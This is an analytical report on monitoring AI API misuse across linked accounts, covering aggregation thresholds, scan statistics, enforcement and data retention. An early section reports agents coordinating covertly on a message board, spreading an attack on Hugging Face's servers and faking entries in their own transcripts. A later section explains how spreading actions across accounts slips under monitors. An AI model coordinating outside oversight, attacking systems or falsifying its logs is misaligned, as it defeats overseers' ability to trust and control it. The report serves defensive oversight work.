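*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs of an operating system, which make it possible to monitor or restrict one program without affecting the others. It also suggests that existing login tokens and API keys could help attribute incidents. This works only if each agent has its own token or key. At OpenAI, many research runs shared one credential for the package service until early July, so it could not show which agent had used it.

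The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) described agent IDs as at an early stage and said it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. OpenAI has since announced related measures for its own systems. It is developing tools to find and stop test runs by workload, agent type or task, and rules that would treat unauthorized coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate.

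The software that launches a run should assign the run's ID, because names that agents choose are unreliable. On 13 July, an agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted at least 19 that published keys and 429 signed messages. In one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Matching signatures prove only that the same key holder wrote both messages, not which run holds the key.

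Links from parent to child runs are easy to record at launch, but they don't cover work that an agent later accepts from a stranger. To track that work, an overseer needs logs of the shared channels, including who read each message and when. METR had to reconstruct much of this information, mainly from transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for the board's address. The transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run, so METR estimated when individual actions happened and checked its method against 20 exact times.

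METR also estimated how complete its collection of agents was. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the collected agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Such a check is rarely possible with linked customer accounts, because nobody has a full list of what the actor did.

Agents must not be able to alter these records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made a false command or result appear. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, so both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different logs.

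Technical resets caused further gaps. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed recent activity from its transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Unless the system also records resets, some messages will appear to have no author.

A group of agents can be hard to judge even with good records. METR's collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits. To read them, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

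### Similar behaviour without contact

Instances with the same weights tend to respond alike to the same situation. If two of them make the same odd choice, they may have communicated, or their common training may have given them the same tendency. Similarly, two unrelated customers whose agents produce the same unusual code may only be using the same model, but a monitor that clusters similar requests could easily group them together.

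In the July incident, for example, the agent that created the main message board did not know about the earlier one. Two other agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes the second did not copy the first.

On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package service with a new copy, which it says erased all the old messages. By 8 July, agents had built another board, using a different method. They could not have learned to do this from the erased messages. OpenAI's explanation is that the research model had been in training while agents could use the old board, and that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication.

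Rare ideas also recur by chance when there are many agents. If one run in 1,000 would find a trick without contact with other runs, about 20 out of 20,000 will.

Shared circumstances can also make agents look coordinated. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so these agents had the same problem as well as similar training. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs. A monitor that links accounts by synchronized pauses would have counted this as evidence of coordination.

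The odds calculation for linking accounts can allow for shared weights if the overseer chooses the right comparison: the pairs without contact should use the same model version on similar tasks. Take two instances with starting odds of 1 to 100 of being in contact, and these invented figures:

| What the two instances share | Pairs in contact | Pairs without contact | Final odds of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
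| An unusual shortcut, compared with other models | 60% | 0.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
| The same shortcut, compared with the same model and task | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 100 |
| A long random file name, compared with the same model and task | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 200 to 1 |

The shortcut makes contact seem more likely than not under the wrong comparison, but hardly changes the odds under the right one. The same calculation applies to whether one person directs two agents.

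### Evidence of communication

The random file name is strong evidence because an agent is very unlikely to invent it independently. Secrets can also be strong evidence, depending on where they came from. The 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent posted on 10 July came from a public dataset, so two agents could have found them separately. Credentials taken from inside Hugging Face's servers would be better evidence, especially if an agent used them before it had access to those servers itself.

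The order of events also helps to distinguish copying from independent invention. About seven minutes after one agent created a mailbox, another inspected it, wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention, and created its own. This was the earliest clear case of mailbox copying that METR found. METR could identify it because it knew what the second agent had read, not just what the agent had posted.

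Behaviour may also change after a message. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy of the method. This strongly suggests that the messages spread the attack. But METR analyzed only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with the tens of thousands that had not. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and those agents might also have been more likely to attack outside systems even without the board.

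A division of labour is further evidence of communication, since agents that share only a disposition would tend to duplicate one another's work. On the board, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could benefit only the others. Their willingness to help may have been a shared disposition, but they ran the specific experiments that other agents had asked them to run, which is evidence of communication.

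A developer can test the two explanations by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a shared channel. A behaviour depends on contact if it appears only with the channel, but not if it is equally common without it. Both explanations can also apply, as they probably did here, when a learned habit of looking for messages leads agents to a channel and the messages then change what the agents do.

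The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants incident investigators to examine whether different model instances colluded. To check this, investigators would need access to the model as well as its transcripts. METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked its own researchers from using it too.

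## Can a monitor use several units at once?

In the Hugging Face incident, a single transcript could show that an agent was breaking the rules, while the message board showed how many agents had joined in. A monitor can use several such units at once by scoring sessions, accounts, linked accounts and organizations side by side and raising an alarm if any group at any level stands out.

Different kinds of misuse stand out at different levels. In the earlier example of 60 mildly suspicious actions on 20 accounts, the expected score was 1.73 for each account but 7.75 for all 20 together. One blatant action with d = 8 has an expected score of 8 in a session of its own but only about 1 in a group of 60 actions, so a monitor that scored only groups of linked accounts would almost certainly miss it.

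### The price in the threshold

More levels mean more tests, so the threshold has to rise to keep the number of false alarms the same. Suppose a provider tests 100,000 accounts a day and accepts one false alarm a day, which gives the threshold of 4.26. If three more levels add 100,000 groups each, the false alarm rate must fall to one in 400,000 tests, and the threshold rises to about 4.56. A set of n purely harmful actions with d = 1 has an expected score of √n, so the smallest set whose expected score reaches the threshold grows from 19 actions to 21.

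Testing more groups raises the threshold only slightly because very high scores quickly become rare. The chance that a harmless group exceeds a threshold t falls roughly in proportion to e^(−t²/2), so testing m times as many groups raises the threshold by about ln(m)/t. Testing ten times as many groups would raise it only to 4.75, or 23 actions.

In practice, levels contain different numbers of groups, so it makes sense to give each level its own threshold. In the next table, each level may raise an average of 0.25 false alarms a day. The numbers of groups are invented, and each of the actor's 60 actions is in a separate session.

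| Level | Groups tested per day | Threshold | Expected score of the actor's groups | Chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1,000,000 | 5.03 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Account | 100,000 | 4.56 | 1.73 | 4.5% |
| Linked accounts | 50,000 | 4.42 | 7.75 | over 99.9% |
| Organization | 10,000 | 4.06 | 0.60 | 0.03% |

A monitor that tested only accounts had an 11% chance of raising an alarm on at least one of the 20 accounts. Testing the extra levels as well lowers the chance of an account-level alarm to 4.5%, so detection is less likely if the provider fails to link the accounts. If the provider does link them, detection is almost certain.

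These thresholds allow only for chance, but real harmless groups also coordinate, and each added level or group gives them another chance to score higher than the misuse. This probably explains why Khilar's multi-group monitor, which scores up to 20 groups instead of one, missed the mixed campaigns that the hollowed version often caught. Khilar recommends running the multi-group version alongside the hollowed one. Each had a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, so running both could produce false alarms in up to 3.8% of weeks.

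### Larger costs

Adding up scores at four levels takes little computation, because the monitor scores each action once and adds the result to four totals. Most of the work is reading the flagged groups, whether a language model or a person does it. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, an alarm on an account with three actions takes a minute and a half to review, but one on an organization with 10,000 actions takes about 83 hours. With one false alarm every four days on organizations of that size, reviewers would spend an average of about 21 hours a day reading them.

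Alarms at different levels are also correlated. If a group of n actions lies inside a group of N, the two groups' standardized scores have a correlation of √(n/N), or 0.71 for a session that contains half of an account's actions. One bad session can therefore set off alarms at several levels.

A common cause can also trigger alarms for many unrelated groups at once. If an update to the scoring model adds 0.1 to every harmless action's score, the standardized score rises by 0.17 for an account with three actions and by 10 for an organization with 10,000. The monitor would then flag nearly every organization of that size on the same day.

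### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic has used a layered system that reduces the amount of text to be read. Its computer-use feature, launched in October 2024, lets Claude operate software by clicking and typing. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference may be visible only across many requests.

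The system works in three steps:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions.
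3. A reviewer reads the reports that the system selects. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic ran this alongside classifiers that judge single interactions and Clio, a system that looks for patterns across many users. Together they cover three levels, but Sumers and colleagues don't describe a step that links multiple accounts to one actor.

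The summaries can reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's own staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. For a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would still not be accurate enough. The reports on whole users are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and say they measured precision and recall, but they don't publish the figures. A summary may also omit a detail that seems trivial in one session but would connect it to another.

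### Searching over groups of many sizes

A monitor with four fixed levels can miss misuse by a group that matches none of them, such as one department of a company. Scan statistics search over groups of many sizes and set the alert threshold to account for the number of groups searched. *A spatial scan statistic* (Kulldorff, 1997) presents the general theory, according to the bibliography of SaTScan, the free software for the method.

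Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, applied a version to emergency-department visits in New York City:

1. The program draws circles around 446 points in and near the city, from a single zip code up to a radius of 5 km. It combines each circle with periods covering the last one to seven days.
2. It calculates how many cases to expect in each circle and period if every zip code's share of the city's cases stayed constant.
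3. It compares the observed cases c with the expected cases μ. If C is the total number of cases, the score is (c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c). The program keeps the highest score among groups with more cases than expected.
4. It shuffles the dates among the cases and repeats the whole search many times, 999 in daily use and 9,999 in a test on a year of past data. The real maximum counts as unusual only if few of the shuffled maxima exceed it.

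The shuffled data go through the same search as the real data, so the comparison accounts for the number of groups and their overlap. In the past data, the strongest signal based on home addresses was 63 cases of diarrhea over two days in 17 zip codes, where 34.7 were expected. By a simple Poisson calculation, an excess that large has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 in a group chosen beforehand. After allowing for the search, Kulldorff and colleagues estimated that a signal this strong would occur by chance once in 5.5 years of daily scans, or in about 1 in 2,000 scans. The search covered at least thousands of overlapping groups, but the correction for it was only about as large as the correction for 50 separate tests.

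The choice of unit still mattered. Kulldorff and colleagues ran the search once by patients' home addresses and once by hospital. At a threshold that should give one false signal a year, the first search found two signals and the second found six, and no signal appeared in both.

Sessions, accounts and organizations form a tree rather than a map. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) adapts the search to trees. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that, in drug safety, the method tests both single diagnoses and whole branches, such as all diseases of the digestive system, and adjusts for the overlap between them. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* uses the method in New York City to look for recent growth in large branches of a pathogen's family tree and in small groups of genetically identical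 samples.

Linked accounts may belong to different organizations, so they don't fit neatly into this tree. A provider could treat them as a network and search its connected parts, but there are far more of these than there are units in the tree. *Changepoint Detection over Graphs with the Spectral Scan Statistic* (2012) describes a full search as computationally intensive and proposes a faster approximation. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) finds that an existing family of network scans doesn't properly account for the size of the search, which makes detection worse.

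Account data would break several of the method's assumptions:

- The New York version assumes that each area's share of cases is normally constant. This prevents false alarms about a security company that always looks suspicious, but it also hides an actor who has misused the service at a steady rate throughout the 30-day comparison period. New accounts have no normal share to compare with.
- Shuffling cases removes harmless coordination between customers, which Khilar found makes thresholds too low.
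- The method reacts to faults in the data. In New York, incomplete hospital records at first produced several highly significant false outbreaks. A provider could see the same after a logging failure.
- A single threshold doesn't treat all group sizes equally. Almeida, Duarte and colleagues (2011), in *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic*, scanned a million random maps for each of two regions. The top-scoring chance clusters were mostly very small, so these largely determined the threshold. Small clusters exceeded it in 3% to 4% of cases instead of the intended 5%, while large ones exceeded it too often.

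Almeida and colleagues suggest comparing each cluster only with clusters of the same size that arise by chance. A provider could similarly set a separate threshold for each range of group sizes.

### Many weak signals without names

A provider may suspect that misuse is slightly raising the scores of many accounts, but have no plausible groups to scan. It can test for this with higher criticism, Donoho and Jin's statistic that counts scores above many cutoffs.

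The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin's statistic measures how far such a count exceeds what chance would produce:

HC = the highest value of √n × (F(α) − α) / √(α × (1 − α)).

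Here n is the number of accounts, α is the share of harmless accounts expected to exceed a given cutoff, and F(α) is the share of all accounts that actually exceed it. One extreme account can dominate the result by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend leaving out cutoffs that fewer than one harmless account would be expected to exceed.

In the example with 60 harmful actions, the test would fail to detect the actor. Among 100,000 harmless accounts, about 298 score above 2.75 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17. Each of the actor's 20 accounts has about a 15% chance of scoring that high, so together they add about three to the count. An excess of four standard deviations would require about 460 such accounts, with nearly 1,400 harmful actions in total. If the provider had linked the accounts, 21 harmful actions would have been enough. The test is better suited to an actor with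 thousands of accounts, since 2,000 of them would roughly double the count.

Even a clear result doesn't show which accounts are harmful. If 460 accounts were harmful, about 367 accounts would score above 2.75, and four in five of those would be harmless. The result would justify looking for links between accounts, but not acting against any of them.

Higher criticism assumes that scores are independent and that the distribution of harmless scores is known. A popular app that changes its standard prompt could push hundreds of accounts over a cutoff at once, which would make the usual variation much larger than 17. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites tests that work when the distribution is unknown but symmetric. Suspicion scores probably aren't symmetric, because most ordinary requests score near zero and a few score much higher.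 In Khilar's tests on real traffic, higher criticism caught at most 1% of campaigns and raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks, against a target of 1%.

### Provisional membership

All these methods become less reliable if the provider assigns accounts to the wrong groups. A monitor can count an account's actions towards several possible groups, weighted by the probability that the account belongs to each, so that it doesn't have to assign the account to a single group.

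Suppose one actor's known accounts contain 15 harmful actions with d = 1. Another account, with nine actions, has a 40% chance of belonging to this actor and a 60% chance of belonging to an ordinary business. Its actions are all harmful in the first case and all harmless in the second. Fixed assignment would put the account with the business, the more likely owner. With provisional membership, the monitor multiplies the account's nine scores by 0.4 and adds them to the actor's total. This multiplies the variance of each of the nine scores by 0.4², so the standard deviation of the total is √(15 + 0.16 × 9), or about 4.05.

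The table gives the chance of an alarm on the actor's group with a threshold of 4.26.

| Treatment of the doubtful account | If it belongs to the actor | If it belongs to the business | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign it to the business | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Assign it to the actor | 74% | 11% | 36% |
| Count it towards the actor at 40% | 63% | 29% | 42% |

The weighted method does best on average when nobody knows who owns the accounts, though it is never the best choice for someone who does know. If a shared payment card later raises the probability of a common owner to 90%, the monitor only has to change the weight, provided it has stored each account's number of actions and total score separately instead of merging them into the group's total.

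The probabilities have to be realistic, which is hard when signals share a cause. They also have to come from evidence other than the suspicion scores, because the normal threshold is too low for a group chosen for its high scores.

Weighting by account also assumes that each account has one owner. On a relay, the monitor would need to weight individual sessions instead, since different customers may have written them. The number of possible links can grow quickly, so a provider would probably ignore very unlikely ones, which loses almost nothing when the account is small. If the doubtful account in the example had a 1% chance of belonging to the actor, its nine actions would raise the expected score only from 3.87 to 3.90, even if they were all harmful.

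## What should happen to the members of a flagged group?

An alarm about a group can be justified even when some of its members are innocent. In the earlier example with 60 harmful actions, a group of 20 accounts run by one actor and 46 run by strangers had about an even chance of setting off an alarm. If the provider banned the whole group, it would close more than twice as many innocent accounts as harmful ones. The enforcement unit (the requests, accounts or people a provider acts against) therefore doesn't have to match the aggregation unit.

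Some of the earlier cases call for one unit when detecting abuse and another when acting on it. A provider can see the whole campaign of the hacktivist who rotated among stolen keys only by combining the traffic from all the keys. But the keys' owners are victims, so the provider should disable the keys and let the owners replace them. Similarly, closing the Facebook accounts whose likes came from malicious browser extensions would have punished people who probably didn't know what the extensions were doing.

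### How sure should a provider be?

Suppose an account belongs to the actor with probability p. Acting against it prevents an amount of harm B if it does belong to the actor, and causes an amount of harm H if it doesn't. On average, acting does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

p > H / (H + B).

The ratios in this table are invented. More dangerous misuse would raise B and lower the minimums.

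| Response | What an innocent member loses | H compared with B | Minimum probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Some privacy | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Refusal of one request | One answer | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Slowing | Time | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Identity verification | Time, and control over an identity document | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ban of an account | Access and perhaps stored work | 19 to 1 | 95% |
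| Ban of an organization | Access for every colleague | 99 to 1 | 99% |

Strong evidence linking an account to a flagged group isn't enough for a ban if the group's activity may have been harmless. If the provider is 95% sure that an account belongs to the group's actor and 98% sure that the actor broke the rules, it is only about 93% sure that it should ban the account.

A group alarm is usually enough to justify closer review. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for developers who use the Gemini models allows staff to review a project by hand if it consistently shows suspicious activity. The reviewers can confirm or correct the automatic classification.

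Refusing a request that is harmful in itself requires no link to the group. The 10% minimum applies when a request looks harmful only when viewed alongside other people's requests. Delays are also easy to reverse, and OpenAI uses them as a first step. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

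Identity verification is a greater burden on an honest customer. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, someone who verifies an organization must give its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own photo ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can ask for a copy of a government ID and makes no exceptions.

The result of an identity check is also evidence of whether a member belongs to the actor. Suppose 95% of honest members pass, and 30% of the actor's accounts also pass because the actor pays people to verify them. If a member has a 50% chance of belonging to the actor, failing the check raises this to about 93%, and passing lowers it to 24%. With these invented figures, a failure alone would fall just short of the 95% minimum for a ban. Anthropic notes that a blurry photo or an expired document can cause a failure,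 so it allows several attempts and then offers help through a form.

Linking accounts to an organization is often easy, because the provider's own records show which accounts are registered to it. The provider also needs to be sure that the organization directed the misuse or failed to stop it after a warning, because an employee can be a confirmed member and have nothing to do with a colleague's requests.

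### The case for acting on the whole actor

Requiring separate evidence of misuse against every account would protect the campaigns that spread their harmful actions most carefully. In the example with 60 harmful actions, the provider would never have enough evidence to ban most of the actor's accounts. Banning accounts one at a time also gives the actor time to open replacements.

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its September 2026 report. It says it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a specific organization, rather than ban the accounts individually, so that it can take "comprehensive enforcement actions" more effectively. It also blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that they belong to an extraction campaign. However, it checks the identity of suspected resellers one account at a time.

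Anthropic banned the dating-app studio's throwaway organizations as well as its employees' own accounts. The organizations apparently existed only to serve the operation, so banning them whole was unlikely to hurt an innocent customer. The ban on employees is harder to judge, because Anthropic doesn't say what each employee had done.

A provider can sometimes act on a whole group without knowing who was behind each account. In the proxy pool that Alibaba allegedly shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi, for example, every account opened with a false identity broke the rules, whichever company was using it. The provider could check each account for a false identity and ban those opened with one.

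This doesn't work for accounts accessed with stolen credentials, because legitimate customers opened them. Anthropic says proxy services often use such credentials alongside fake accounts.

### The case for acting on what each account did

Even accurate linking harms many innocent people when the groups are large. If a provider bans 5,000 linked accounts and each has a 95% chance of belonging to the actor, it should expect about 250 of them to belong to other people. At SynchroTrap's precision of 99%, about 20,000 of the two million accounts it flagged would have been harmless.

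Most public complaints about bans of whole organizations come from the customers. In April 2026 Patricio Molina, an executive at the Argentine financial company Belo, wrote that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of Belo's accounts. Anthropic's email, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations but did not specify the rule or conduct involved. Belo regained access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina called the suspension a false positive, but neither article includes Anthropic's explanation.

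The email also said that Anthropic's team had reviewed the signals before the ban. If Molina is right, human review failed to prevent the mistake. This may happen when reviewers see only the evidence that misled the automatic system, so reading a sample of the group's other work would probably help them.

A second complaint from April is less certain. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post by alpinisme, says that an agricultural technology company lost about 70 accounts overnight without warning. Raw Signal quotes a Reddit post that gives a figure of about 110 users for what appears to be the same ban. Anthropic has not confirmed either version.

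If alpinisme's account is accurate, the ban was too broad and too narrow. It shut out every employee, including the administrators, who could no longer see usage or bills. But the company's separate API account kept working, so any employee who was misusing Claude might have been able to continue there. alpinisme also argues that if one person's conduct can end a company's access, a disgruntled employee could cause a ban on purpose.

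Each company's accounts did belong together, so neither case was a false merge. A wrongful ban of linked strangers would probably attract less attention, because each person would know only about their own ban.

A provider may also act against everyone because it can't tell the members apart. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all users and argued that the order's scope left it no choice (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was complying with an order rather than responding to misuse, but a provider faces the same problem when it knows that a platform has an offender and can't identify the person.

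### One offender among 5,000 users

In an invented example, a platform has 5,000 users, one of whom is an offender, and each user sends 20 requests a day. The organization that runs the platform also has another product with 2,000 users, and 60 of its employees use the model themselves.

| Response | If the provider can single out the offender | If it can act only on the whole account |
|---|---|---|
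| Review of a week's requests | Staff read 140 requests | Staff must search 700,000 requests |
| Refusal of one harmful request | No innocent user loses anything | No innocent user loses anything |
| Ten-second delay on every request for a week | Only the offender waits | Innocent users wait about 1,940 hours in total |
| Identity check that 2% of honest people fail | No innocent user has to take it | About 100 innocent users lose access |
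| Ban | Only the offender loses access | 4,999 innocent users lose access |
| Ban of the organization | Not possible for one user | 7,059 innocent people lose access |

Even if the provider is certain that the platform has an offender, any given user has a 0.02% chance of being that person. That chance is below every minimum in the earlier table, so the provider should start with the suspicious sessions and ask the platform who sent them.

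End-user identifiers can move a platform from the right-hand column to the middle one. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may use them to temporarily cut off a single user of its cyber models after human review and warnings. But the more precise measure isn't always milder, because OpenAI still has no way to reverse a full block on an identifier.

Enforcement can also affect services other than AI. Google lists contact by email, temporary limits and temporary suspension before account closure, which it calls a last resort, but closure can cover other Google services too. In February 2026 Tech Digest reported complaints that restrictions over third-party AI tools had in some cases blocked Gmail and Google Workspace, its office software. These were users' claims in a small outlet, but losing an email account would greatly increase the harm to someone wrongly merged into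 a flagged group.

### What appeals can correct

The main providers all offer some way to challenge a restriction. Google says it sends an appeal link with a suspension or closure. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access before its seven-day restriction ends, and acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security work. Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach an appeal form. Its help page says that members whose own accounts are in good standing can also request a review of their organization if it is on hold.

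Anthropic reports that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%.

Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. Appeals in the first half of 2026 equalled only 3.5% of the bans, and innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than someone with thousands of disposable accounts. Some innocent people will also not appeal. The figures don't separate bans based on links from bans based on an account's own conduct, so they can't show how often linking led to a wrongful ban.

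Customers will find it difficult to appeal a link to a flagged group if they don't know what the link was, but publishing the exact evidence would help malicious actors remove it next time. A reasonable compromise would be to name the type of evidence, such as a shared payment method. Participants in a training course could then explain why one card had paid for all of them.

### Slowing a group at random

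A provider that isn't sure enough to ban a group could first test whether its accounts share work with others. Khilar proposes slowing the group at random times and checking whether other accounts become busier. In the simulated version, the test has four steps:

1. The provider chooses a flagged group, a separate set of accounts to watch, and 12 blocks of one week each.
2. It decides at random, with even odds, whether to slow the group in each week. At least one week must be slow and one normal, which leaves 4,094 possible schedules.
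3. It compares the watched accounts' relevant activity after slow and normal weeks, both in the same week and one week later, and keeps the larger difference.
4. It repeats the calculation for all the schedules that it could have drawn. If no more than 1% of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, the watched accounts probably react to the slowing.

The comparison is valid even if ordinary traffic drifts or an attacker has influenced past weeks, because the random schedule doesn't depend on either. In 120 simulated runs without any reaction, the test raised one false alarm.

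Khilar tried the test on a simulated campaign with 50 accounts, about half of them in the flagged group. It caught the campaign in every run where the campaign moved slowed work to its other accounts within about a week. A campaign that didn't move the work escaped detection but lost 40% of its output. The test also finds nothing if the flagged group already contains the whole campaign, as it did in a population of 10,000 accounts.

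Legitimate teams often move work automatically too, to avoid being held up by a slow connection. When Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts that did this, with half of them in the flagged group, the test raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs. An alarm is therefore good evidence that accounts share work but almost no evidence that the work is harmful, since it multiplies the odds of a campaign rather than such a team by only 1.02 to 1.22.

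The result would mean more if the accounts had claimed to be unrelated. A company can explain why its own accounts take over one another's work, but 20 supposed strangers would have much more trouble explaining it. Even then, Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement.

The test would also take about a quarter of a year with 12 weekly blocks, and Khilar estimates that a provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detects. Using seven blocks would be faster and allow 126 schedules, but the result could reach the 1% level only if the real schedule gave a larger difference than all the others. Shorter blocks would also save time but might miss a campaign that moved its work after a delay. A provider that already has strong evidence of serious harm shouldn't wait for the test, but the test could be useful for a suspected extraction campaign in which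 the links are doubtful and a wrongful ban would cut off many customers.

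## What does linking cost users in privacy, and what is lost without stored records?

A provider can't link accounts, check a ban or run a twelve-week slowing test without records of what its customers did, and almost all of those records concern people who did nothing wrong.

The cost to those people depends on what the provider keeps:

| Record | What the provider can do with it | What it may reveal about an innocent customer |
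|---|---|---|
| Content (prompts and answers) | Read sessions side by side, check alarms, rescore old requests | Anything the customer wrote, including about other people |
| Embeddings | Group similar requests from different accounts | Topics, such as an illness or a lawsuit |
| Suspicion scores | Add up evidence over time | That a classifier found the customer suspicious, perhaps wrongly |
| Identity data (names, cards, network addresses, devices, times) | Link accounts and check who holds them | Employer, location, working hours, and who shares a card or device |

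Stored scores reveal the least about users, but they are enough for much of the detection. Suppose the actor with 60 mildly suspicious actions spreads them evenly over six months, and the provider has linked all the accounts. With a threshold of 4.26, a monitor that judges each action alone has about a 3% chance of ever raising an alarm. Adding up the scores monthly raises the chance to 58%, and adding them up quarterly raises it to 99%, without the provider having to store any content.

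But an alarm based only on scores is hard to act on, because a reviewer can't see whether the 60 requests fit together or whether the classifier misread a security company's ordinary work. The provider still needs identity data to know which scores to add together.

### What the main providers keep

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store prompts and answers after it replies. The arrangement is mostly for approved business customers, and it rarely covers every record. For example, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

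Most of the terms below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and two Anthropic documents, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, including Fable 5.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long | Review for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI uses the logs to enforce its rules |
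| OpenAI API, "Private Retention" | Encrypted content | Not specified | Automatic, with no human review unless the law requires it |
| Anthropic API, default | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, but up to 2 years if flagged (7 for scores) | Anthropic can keep content longer to enforce its rules |
| Anthropic, covered models | Prompts and answers | 30 days, longer if flagged | A few approved staff may read flagged content, and a log records each access |
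| Google Cloud, models outside its "Frontier" and "Advanced AI" categories | Prompts connected with suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Human review is possible |

Google's limit was 30 days in an earlier version of its policy. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from one customer for one model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It must tell the customer in writing, and its staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

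False alarms also affect privacy because flagged content is kept for two years. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1.47% of conversations, the rate in the clustering monitor's harder test, two years of mistakes would add up to about 11 days' worth of all traffic, compared with 30 days' worth in the ordinary store. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would add up to less than one day's worth.

### A platform behind zero retention

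Anthropic's strongest example of what is lost without stored records is the research platform that sent its users' requests through a zero-retention service. The classifier blocked the requests that prompted the investigation without needing stored history, but Anthropic couldn't go back and read the content of the platform's other traffic because the service hadn't retained it.

The platform's developers made the investigation easier by also using Claude through accounts outside that service. There, they described the researchers as customers who disliked the classifier's refusals. Anthropic therefore probably learned what the platform was for partly from content it could read.

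In Anthropic's view, safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires evidence about accounts and institutions, together with "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention". The case is good evidence that stored content helps investigators understand an operation, but weaker evidence that retention would have stopped this one. The operator returned within days and later developed the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, even though Anthropic keeps consumer chats.

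The same report gives an idea of the privacy cost. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the search mainly exposed work that was not dangerous, even if some of the researchers had evaded regional restrictions.

### The customers' objections

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its covered models, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Its reason was that some attacks, such as jailbreak attempts that use hundreds of versions of one prompt, are visible only across many requests.

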